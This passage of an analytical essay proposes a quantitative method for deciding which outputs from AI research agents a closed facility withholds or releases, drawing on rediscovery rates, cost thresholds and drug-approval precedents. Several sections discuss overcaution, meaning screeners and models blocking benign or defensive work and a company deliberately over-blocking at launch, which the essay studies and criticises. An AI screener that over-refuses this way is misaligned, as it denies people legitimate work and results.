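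A closed facility that says nothing about its withheld outputs won't draw many people into searching for them this way, so rediscovery will probably take longer than two months. But the outputs it releases may reveal the ones it withholds. Four months before the announcement, Gidney and his colleagues had published a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm that included a way to multiply numbers using less memory. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of the attack. They knew that anyone who combined the two papers could work out the circuits, and Schrottenloher did. The facility in the running example releases 9,410 outputs, and some of them may contain most of what an outsider needs to reconstruct a withheld one.

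### When outsiders have the same model

In July 2026, two groups submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which is meant to stop an eavesdropper from turning one encrypted message into two usable copies. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan of MIT wrote one paper, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai of the University of California wrote the other. Both papers credit the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Ragavan guided the model through a series of two-hour sessions, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system designed to propose and criticise solutions.

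These discoveries were not fully independent, since Ragavan and Sahai had heard someone pose the question at the same talk earlier that month. But the case suggests that k can change suddenly. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. If an agent in a closed facility had found the proof then, the world might have waited two years for it, whereas if the agent had found it on the morning of the submissions, the wait would have been a few hours.

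The rediscovery time for results found by AI agents may depend mostly on how soon outsiders get a model as good as the facility's. That wait can be short. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* recounts that in May 2026 the mathematician Xiao Ma used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a publicly available model, to reproduce a result that OpenAI had obtained with an unreleased one. But Ma already knew from OpenAI's announcement that there was a result to find.

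A sudden jump in k breaks the assumption of a constant rate, but it changes the estimate only a little. If rediscovery comes after exactly five years, the loss is 4.6 years of benefit, compared with 4.3 if it comes at random after five years on average. When benefits are constant and the wait is fairly short, the loss depends almost entirely on the average wait.

Competing companies can also reach the same result with different models. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The proofs came out about four hours apart. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that they share some ideas but differ at several key steps. The gap between publications doesn't show how far apart the discoveries were, because one company may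 have had its proof for weeks and published when it saw the other's.

### Estimating the rate of rediscovery

These cases are weak evidence that someone will soon find almost anything a facility withholds. We know about them because someone did find the result again, and they involve famous or well-advertised problems with many able people and models working on them. A paper on enzyme stability may answer a question that nobody else has thought to ask, and a powerful public model won't rediscover the answer until someone asks.

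Leaving out the results that nobody has found again can bias the estimate badly. Suppose a facility follows 100 withheld outputs for two years, and the true k is 0.2. Outsiders will rediscover about 33 of them, after an average of 0.93 years. Someone who looked only at those 33 would put k at about 1.1 and the loss at 0.9 years of benefit per output. The correct method divides the number of rediscoveries by all the time that outputs spent waiting, including the 67 that are still waiting:

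k = 33 / (33 × 0.93 + 67 × 2) = 33 / 165 = 0.2.

The loss is then 4.3 years of benefit per output, almost five times as much.

A facility could collect these figures with fairly little effort. It would copy new public papers into the facility in bulk, because searching for particular topics from outside might reveal what it was withholding. An AI model could compare the new papers with the withheld outputs, and a cleared expert would confirm each match. Some matches may be partial, where an outside paper contains the main idea without the part that makes it useful. The facility should record these separately and report k with and without them.

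The waiting time for a new output can't be observed yet, but the facility can run the best publicly available model internally on the same question. If that model finds the result in three out of ten attempts, the public could probably have it as soon as somebody asked. The attempts must start from the question alone, because a hint about the answer would make rediscovery look too easy.

One average k for the whole pile is not enough either. Suppose that 400 of the 495 false positives in the running example have a k of 2, the other 95 have a k of 0.2, and each is worth the same amount a year. Withholding the 400 loses about 197 years of benefit in total and withholding the 95 loses about 413, so most of the loss comes from the results that hardly anyone else is looking for. Using the average k of 1.65 for all 495 would give a total of about 290 years, less than half the true figure of 610.

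### Putting a figure on the yearly benefit

Even a good estimate of k gives the loss only in years of benefit. To convert that loss into money or lives saved, we need v, and none of the four obvious ways to estimate v works well alone.

One way to estimate the yearly benefit of a withheld result is to ask cleared experts. They can read the whole output and consider uses that haven't happened yet, which records can't show. But their estimates are likely to vary widely. Suppose five experts put the yearly benefit of the enzyme method at $100,000, $500,000, $2 million, $5 million and $40 million. The median is $2 million, but the mean is $9.5 million, mostly because of one expert's estimate. The facility can test the panel by mixing in older papers whose use is already known, and give less weight to experts whose estimates for those papers were far off.

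We should ask experts how much people would gain in a year from having the result compared with not having it, and estimate k separately. If we instead ask how much the world would lose if the output were withheld, a sensible expert will allow for the chance that someone else finds it. Dividing that answer by r + k would then count that chance twice.

For each withheld output, the facility could instead pick, say, 20 released outputs from the same field and month, with similar predicted importance, and count how often other papers cite them. This relies on what people did instead of what experts imagine, and it costs little. But withheld outputs may be more valuable than released ones that look similar. If the difference were as large as the gap in citations between secret and ordinary wartime patents, this method would underestimate v by about a third. A very unusual result may also have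 no good match. And a citation has no fixed value in money or health, so this method is better for ranking outputs than for putting a value on them.

Patent owners have to pay fees to keep a patent in force, so when they let one lapse, we learn that it was worth less to them than the fee. Economists have also inferred the value of patents from how a company's share price moved when the patent office granted them. Both methods measure what the owner gains, which is usually a small part of the benefit. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. If that applied to the enzyme method, a patent that earned its owner $40,000 a year would mean a benefit of $2 million a year. But 2% is an average across the whole economy and could be far wrong for any one invention. Nobody can patent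 a theorem, so these methods also leave out much of what AI agents have been producing.

The last approach estimates the cost of producing the result again. A facility knows this better than anything else about an output, because it has the computing bill. The cost is a poor measure of v, since a cheap discovery can be very valuable, but it can set an upper limit on the loss. If the enzyme method is worth $2 million a year and outsiders could reproduce it in two weeks for $50,000, they need lose no more than about $127,000, which is the $50,000 plus two weeks of the method's value.

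That ceiling holds only if outsiders know what to look for. The facility's agents may have run 200 projects at $5,000 each before one produced a result this useful, and an outsider starting from nothing would have to pay for the failures too. Finding something equally good would then cost $1 million instead of $5,000. For most withheld outputs, no outsider knows there is anything to reproduce, so the ceiling doesn't apply until somebody happens to ask the question the output answers.

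It makes sense to combine these methods. Citations to matched papers can put the outputs in a rough order, which also helps the facility sample the rare valuable ones, and experts can then price the few at the top. Where a patent value or a reproduction cost exists, the facility can use it to check whether the experts' figure is plausible. The estimate will still be rough. At $2 million a year, the enzyme method's loss is $8.7 million if k is 0.2 and about $1 million if k is 2. At $9.5 million a year, the loss is $41 million or $4.7 million, respectively.

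### Quick rediscovery also shortens the protection

When k is high, wrongly withholding a safe output loses less benefit, but withholding a hazardous one also prevents less harm. If releasing an output would do harm worth h a year, then withholding it prevents an expected harm of h / (r + k), by the same reasoning as before. When k is 2, the facility gets only half a year of protection on average. As long as whoever finds the result next also publishes it, a higher k reduces the benefit lost and the harm prevented in the same proportion, so it changes how much the decision matters but not which decision is better.

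This symmetry fails when defenders can use the delay. Two months would be plenty of time for most websites to patch a software flaw, but very little time to replace elliptic curve cryptography. Babbush and colleagues had argued that such a hard-to-fix weakness justified an unusually long period of secrecy. Gidney, one of those colleagues, concluded after Schrottenloher's preprint that zero-knowledge proofs had brought negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and that researchers should publish openly. Judging by this case, he seems right about the benefits, at least when the holder of a secret announces that it exists.

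The symmetry also fails if the next person to find the result is an attacker who keeps it quiet. Withholding then no longer protects anyone, but the public still doesn't have the result. Suppose attackers find a withheld result at a rate of 1 a year and open researchers find it at a rate of 0.2 a year. Either kind of discovery brings about the harm, so withholding the result prevents 0.8 years of harm, while losing 4.3 years of benefit. Releasing it would do more good than harm unless the yearly harm were more than five times the yearly benefit.

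## Setting a release threshold when the two errors differ in cost

A screener usually has to decide without knowing whether an output is hazardous. If releasing a hazardous output and withholding a benign one did equal damage, the screener could withhold any output that was more likely than not to be hazardous. Releasing a hazardous output can do far more damage, so the threshold should be below 50%, by an amount that depends on the ratio between the two harms.

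### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that an output is hazardous. Let H be the net harm from releasing a hazardous output and B the net benefit lost by withholding a benign one. Releasing the output has an expected cost of pH, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The screener should withhold the output when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + H).

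This applies the general principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

If H is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the screener should withhold a paper with a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If an audit shows that B is five times what the facility thought, the threshold rises to 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, and the screener should release the same paper. The threshold usually stays the same when others would soon rediscover the result, because B and H shrink in the same proportion.

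The rule works best when the facility estimates B and H separately for each output. Suppose H is 1,000 times the value of an ordinary paper. A paper worth 100 ordinary ones then has a threshold of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. A screener who applied the ordinary paper's threshold of 0.1% to everything would withhold the most valuable papers on very slight suspicion.

The rule also works only if p is a real probability, and a screening model's score may not be one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies a similar rule to filters that keep planted documents away from AI systems that look things up. The rule fails there when developers calibrate the filter at one rate of bad documents and use it at another. Suppose a facility trains its screening model on a test set in which half the items are hazardous, but only 1% of the agents' outputs are. A score of 10% then corresponds to a real probability of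 about 0.1%. If the facility withheld everything that scored above 0.1%, it would stop papers with as little as a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hazardous.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* also prices a third option, asking a person to look more closely. Suppose B is $1 million, H is $1 billion, and a review costs $50,000 and always gives the right answer. The review is worth its cost whenever p is between 0.005% and 95%, which covers nearly every doubtful output.

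Real reviewers make mistakes, so their approval is weaker evidence of safety. If a paper has a 1% chance of being hazardous, and an expert who is right 90% of the time judges it benign, the chance falls to 0.11%, which is still just above the threshold. A second expert who agreed would bring it down to about 0.01%, but only if the two experts make their mistakes independently, and people with the same training often don't.

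### Why the average withheld output is the wrong guide

Of the 590 withheld outputs in the running example, 495 (84%) are benign and 95 are hazardous. Releasing them all would be worthwhile only if H were less than 5.2 times B, so the high share of benign outputs does not by itself justify a looser threshold.

A facility that loosens its threshold slightly releases only the outputs that the screener came closest to releasing before. Suppose that the 200 least worrying of the 590 withheld outputs contain 199 benign outputs and 1 hazardous one. Releasing those 200 is worthwhile if H is less than 199 times B, so the case for it is far stronger than the average over all 590 suggests. The case for releasing the other 390 is far weaker, since almost a quarter of them are hazardous.

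The average released output is just as misleading. Only 1 in 1,882 is hazardous, but suppose that four of the five misses are among the 1,000 released outputs that the screener found most doubtful. Withholding those 1,000 as well would stop 4 hazardous outputs but also 996 benign ones, which is worthwhile if H is more than 249 times B.

The table compares the three thresholds. The total costs are in units of B.

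| Threshold | Benign withheld | Hazardous released | Cost if H = 100B | Cost if H = 220B | Cost if H = 1,000B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looser | 296 | 6 | 896 | 1,616 | 6,296 |
| Current | 495 | 5 | 995 | 1,595 | 5,495 |
| Stricter | 1,491 | 1 | 1,591 | 1,711 | 2,491 |

The current threshold is the best of the three only if H is between 199 and 249 times B. If H is 1,000 times B, the facility should withhold three times as many benign outputs as it does now, even though most of the outputs it now withholds are harmless.

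Auditors who want to help set the threshold should therefore concentrate on outputs just above and below it. A random sample of 100 of the 590 withheld outputs would include only about 34 of the 200 marginal ones, and would have a 17% chance of including the one marginal output that is hazardous.

Even a concentrated audit requires a lot of reading. If auditors read 100 marginal outputs and find nothing hazardous, the true hazard rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate release would be justified only if H were less than about 32 times B. They would have to read about 600 outputs without finding a hazard to show that the rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Experts who misjudge one benign output in ten would also raise dozens of false alarms, and a second panel would have to check each one. Most facilities would need to pool several years of marginal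 outputs to reach these sample sizes.

### How precise the estimates must be

The false-positive rate doesn't appear in the threshold rule. An audit of 100 withheld outputs gives an estimate of about 440 to 540 false positives, so the uncertainty in the current screen's total cost is about 100 units. If H is 1,000 times B, the stricter threshold has a total cost 3,004 units lower than the current one, so measuring the false-positive rate more precisely would not change the choice between them.

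An error in B could change how the thresholds compare. If B is five times larger than the facility thought, H is only 200 times B, the looser and current thresholds are nearly tied, and the stricter one is the worst of the three.

H is usually the least certain quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* includes forecasts of the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. To estimate H, they would also have to judge how much a single paper adds to that risk.

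People who roughly agree about probabilities may still disagree about how much harm to expect. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that help many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that increase would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, a tenth of the other estimate. The first estimate is higher mainly because it assumes about 1.4 million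 deaths per epidemic.

Neither estimate is for a single paper, and nobody has measured what fraction of the $100 billion one hazardous paper would contribute. If it were a thousandth, H would be $100 million a year, and the threshold for an output worth $2 million a year would be 2%. If it were a ten-thousandth, the threshold would be 17%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends using expected harm to set misuse limits, but finds the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical limit. Work on estimating expected harm has progressed further for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine detailed models of how AI could help attackers, using estimates from human experts and from AI models that simulate experts. The results are very uncertain, but publishing them lets other experts pinpoint where they disagree.

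A facility that can't estimate H can still ask whether H is above or below the level at which its decision would change. Doctors reason in a similar way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Decision curve analysis compares a test with treating everyone and with treating no one, over a range of such ratios.

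In the running example, the current screen is better than releasing everything when H is more than 5.2 times B, and better than releasing nothing when H is less than 1,881 times B. A facility whose managers believe that H is 5,000 times B would therefore do better to release nothing than to keep its current screen, though screening with the stricter threshold would still be worthwhile at that ratio.

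A facility should choose its range of ratios before it sees the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a diagnostic model, using thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts about 2.3 times as much.

A better estimate of the false-positive rate does matter for some decisions. If two screens catch the same hazardous outputs, H cancels out and the one with fewer false positives is better. The estimate also helps a facility decide how much to spend on screening. Halving a false-positive rate of 5% would release about 248 more outputs. If each were worth $1 million, that would be $248 million, enough to pay for many reviewers.

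An audit is also more useful where the harm is limited and fairly well understood, as with a software flaw that most users can fix within days. If H is 20 times B, the threshold is 4.8%, and a sample of 100 is usually enough to distinguish a group of outputs in which 1% are hazardous from one in which 10% are.

### The objection from catastrophe

The threshold rule implies that enough better enzymes would make up for a pandemic. Many people will find that unacceptable, because the people who die in the pandemic don't share in the benefits. Also, when estimates of H differ by a factor of 200, a calculation can make a decision look better supported than it is, and anyone who wants to release a paper can pick a low estimate.

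The alternative is to fix the highest acceptable miss rate and then withhold as few benign outputs as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, and *Imbalanced classification* (2020) reviews it alongside the method of weighting errors by cost. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) argues that it suits problems like disease screening, where harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify.

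In the running example, the current threshold meets a 5% cap on misses. A 1% cap would require the stricter threshold, which stops 4 more hazardous outputs and 996 more benign ones. Choosing the 1% cap therefore means deciding, in effect, that stopping one hazardous output is worth losing 249 benign ones. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves the capped problem by turning it into a cost-weighted one. A cap still involves the same trade-off, but people who can't agree on a value for H might agree on a cap, and an optimistic estimate of the benefits can't loosen it.

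*Tightening Control* notes that a rule fitted to limited data can't both approach the best possible rule and be guaranteed to stay within the cap. If a screener misses 5 of 100 known hazardous test items, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Showing with 95% confidence that it satisfies a 5% cap would require it to miss no more than 1 of the 100, and a 1% cap would require it to catch all of about 300.

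A cap on the miss rate also doesn't limit the harm as the facility grows. With 100 hazardous outputs a year, a 5% miss rate means 5 releases, but with 10,000 it means 500. A cap on the expected number of misses each year would avoid this.

The best reply to the objection that we should never risk a catastrophe is that some of the withheld work would have prevented one. The experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. A paper on spotting outbreaks early that lowered this risk by a hundredth of its level would save an expected 3 lives a year, and a paper that raised it by the same amount would cause an expected 3 deaths a year. A rule against ever risking a catastrophe would therefore forbid withholding the first paper as well as releasing the second.

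The tests on harmless requests suggested that screeners are quite likely to stop defensive work, because it names the dangers it is meant to prevent. To credit such work properly, a facility needs a way to score it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking how much an answer could improve a system's security and how often legitimate defenders need such answers. It also suggests allowing for technical difficulty, because a hard answer may give defenders something they could not have worked out themselves. A screener could ask the same questions about a paper.

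The reply doesn't justify treating attack and defence alike. A defence doesn't work until people adopt it, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Researchers can also describe almost anything as defensive.

A mixed rule seems best. For the few kinds of output that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, the facility would cap the expected number of misses and compare lives at risk from release with lives at risk from secrecy. It would use the threshold rule for everything else. Someone would still have to decide what chance of catastrophe is too small to count, which is also a trade-off, but most papers on enzymes and geometry would clearly fall under the threshold rule.

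### The precedent of drug approval

Drug regulators face the same two errors. Approving a drug that doesn't work is like releasing a hazardous output, and rejecting one that works is like withholding a benign one. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for trials in which an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the error rate that would minimise the total expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional rate was too lenient.

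Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version with the same title. They measured harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Using American data on injuries from medical treatment, they put the harm to a patient from an ineffective drug at 0.07 for every disease. They set the harm from going without an effective drug equal to the disease's severity, which they calculated from deaths and years of disability. They assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working, added the harm that patients suffer while a trial is running, and looked for the trial size and pass mark that gave the lowest expected harm.

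| Disease | Severity | Best error rate (2015 version) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The threshold rule also applies here. With B at 0.71 and H at 0.07, the regulator should reject a drug for pancreatic cancer only if the chance that it is ineffective is above 0.71/0.78, or 91%. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 42%. The error rates in the table are much lower because they give the share of ineffective drugs that are approved, and a large trial screens out most of those drugs even under a lenient approval standard.

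The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 80% of candidate drugs were ineffective instead of 50%, the best error rate for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would be about 14%, half the published figure. The model also leaves out the money that patients would spend on useless drugs, which makes approval look better than it is.

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) instead weighs the two errors using a survey of how much risk people with heart failure would accept from an implanted device in exchange for living longer or being more active. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best error rate was 3.2%, though it could fall below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients. Several of the researchers worked at the FDA.

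This method would be harder to use for AI research. A heart patient bears both risks, so it is reasonable to ask the patient to weigh them, but most of the people who would die in an outbreak would not profit from a better enzyme. A regulator can also withdraw a drug, but nobody can take back the information in a published paper. A facility can therefore copy the method but would need to set its own error rates.

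Regulators have been slow to use such calculations. In January 2026 the FDA accepted in a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), that companies might design a trial to minimise the expected loss from both errors. The next month two of the agency's leaders, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally require one trial with supporting evidence instead of two. They acknowledged that an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial but only a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argued that knowledge of how drugs work now provides much of the reassurance that a second trial used to give, and noted that each trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

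By Isakov and colleagues' figures, requiring two trials was far too strict even for prostate cancer, and requiring only one is somewhat too lenient for it. The change to one trial may well be an improvement for most serious diseases. But Prasad and Makary did not calculate the costs of the two errors, and the new default doesn't vary with the severity of the disease. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials also had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

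### What screeners are blamed for

One explanation for strict drug regulation is that officials suffer more for approving a bad drug than for rejecting a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece, argues that newspapers can name some of the people killed by a bad drug, but those who die because the FDA rejected a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". Screeners in a closed facility have an even stronger reason for caution, because nobody outside knows that a withheld paper exists, whereas the manufacturer of a rejected drug will complain.

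Suppose that H is 1,000 times B, and that a screener gets the full blame for every miss but hears about only 2% of false positives. For her the ratio is 50,000 to 1, so she will withhold anything with more than a 0.002% chance of being hazardous. That threshold is 50 times stricter than it should be. If auditors read 100 of the 590 withheld outputs and tell her about the mistakes, she learns of roughly 17% of her false positives, and her threshold rises to 0.017%. An audit can therefore reduce overcaution even if its estimate of the false-positive rate is too rough to be much use.

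Some incentives favour release. Investigators trace few misuses back to a particular paper, so screeners also escape blame for many of the harmful papers they release. A company gains publicity by releasing a proof of a famous theorem, so its managers may press the screener to approve it. Useful but unglamorous papers are probably most at risk of being withheld, because no one argues for them.

Paying or promoting screeners based on both types of error would help, as long as each error counts in proportion to the harm it does. But real misses are so rare that a careless screener could go years without a known miss. It would be fairer to judge screeners on test items whose status the facility already knows.

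### A procedure that outsiders could trust

A facility that sets its own threshold, estimates its own errors and publishes only what it likes will not convince many people. It could start to earn trust by writing a plan before anyone draws a sample. The plan would give the range of values for H and B, the sample size, the rule for settling disagreements between experts, and the results that would lead the facility to loosen or tighten its threshold. For example, the facility might promise to release a certain kind of marginal output if auditors read 600 examples and find none hazardous.

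Under the FDA's draft guidance, companies similarly have to specify the criteria for success and any prior assumptions before a trial begins. According to the guidance, deciding how to use earlier trials before seeing their results can also be an advantage. A closed facility could file its plan with an outside body so that nobody could adjust it afterwards to suit the findings. That body would also choose the auditors and draw the sample.

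The facility should then report both errors in a single ledger and in the same units. Suppose that auditors read 100 withheld outputs and judge 84 benign, and also read 1,000 released outputs and find none hazardous. If H is 1,000 times B, and the auditors made no mistakes, the ledger would look like this:

| Error | Found in the sample | Range for the whole facility | Cost in units of B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
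| Benign outputs withheld | 84 of 100 | 440–540 | 440–540 |
| Hazardous outputs released | 0 of 1,000 | 0–28 | 0–28,000 |

A facility would look overcautious if it published only the first row, and perfectly safe if it published only the "0 of 1,000" in the second. Together, the rows show that auditors should read more of the released outputs next. The sample of 1,000 had a 57% chance of missing all five hazardous outputs, and released outputs are also cheaper to audit because no one needs a clearance to read them.

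The ledger should show how the totals change with different values of H, because readers will disagree about H. A company that deliberately over-blocks, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, could use the ledger to state the ratio of H to B it had in mind. Outsiders could then dispute that ratio instead of guessing at the company's motives. If the company's decisions on borderline outputs imply that H is 200 times B, but its managers say H is 1,000 times B, the threshold is too loose by their own standard.

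Finally, every decision to withhold an output should have an expiry date. The wartime secrecy orders showed how much it matters whether officials have to justify secrecy or justify release, and Prasad and Makary make the related argument that defaults anchor institutions. A decision might lapse after two years unless a reviewer who had no part in it renews it and records why. At two days per output, rereading 590 outputs would take 1,180 working days, or about a year's work for five full-time experts.

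The expiry date for withholding an output could be a few months away for a software flaw that users are already repairing, and many years away for an attack on encryption that protects old messages. For anything that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the design of a pandemic virus, expiry should only trigger a new review, because a missed deadline or a shortage of staff must never be enough to release it.
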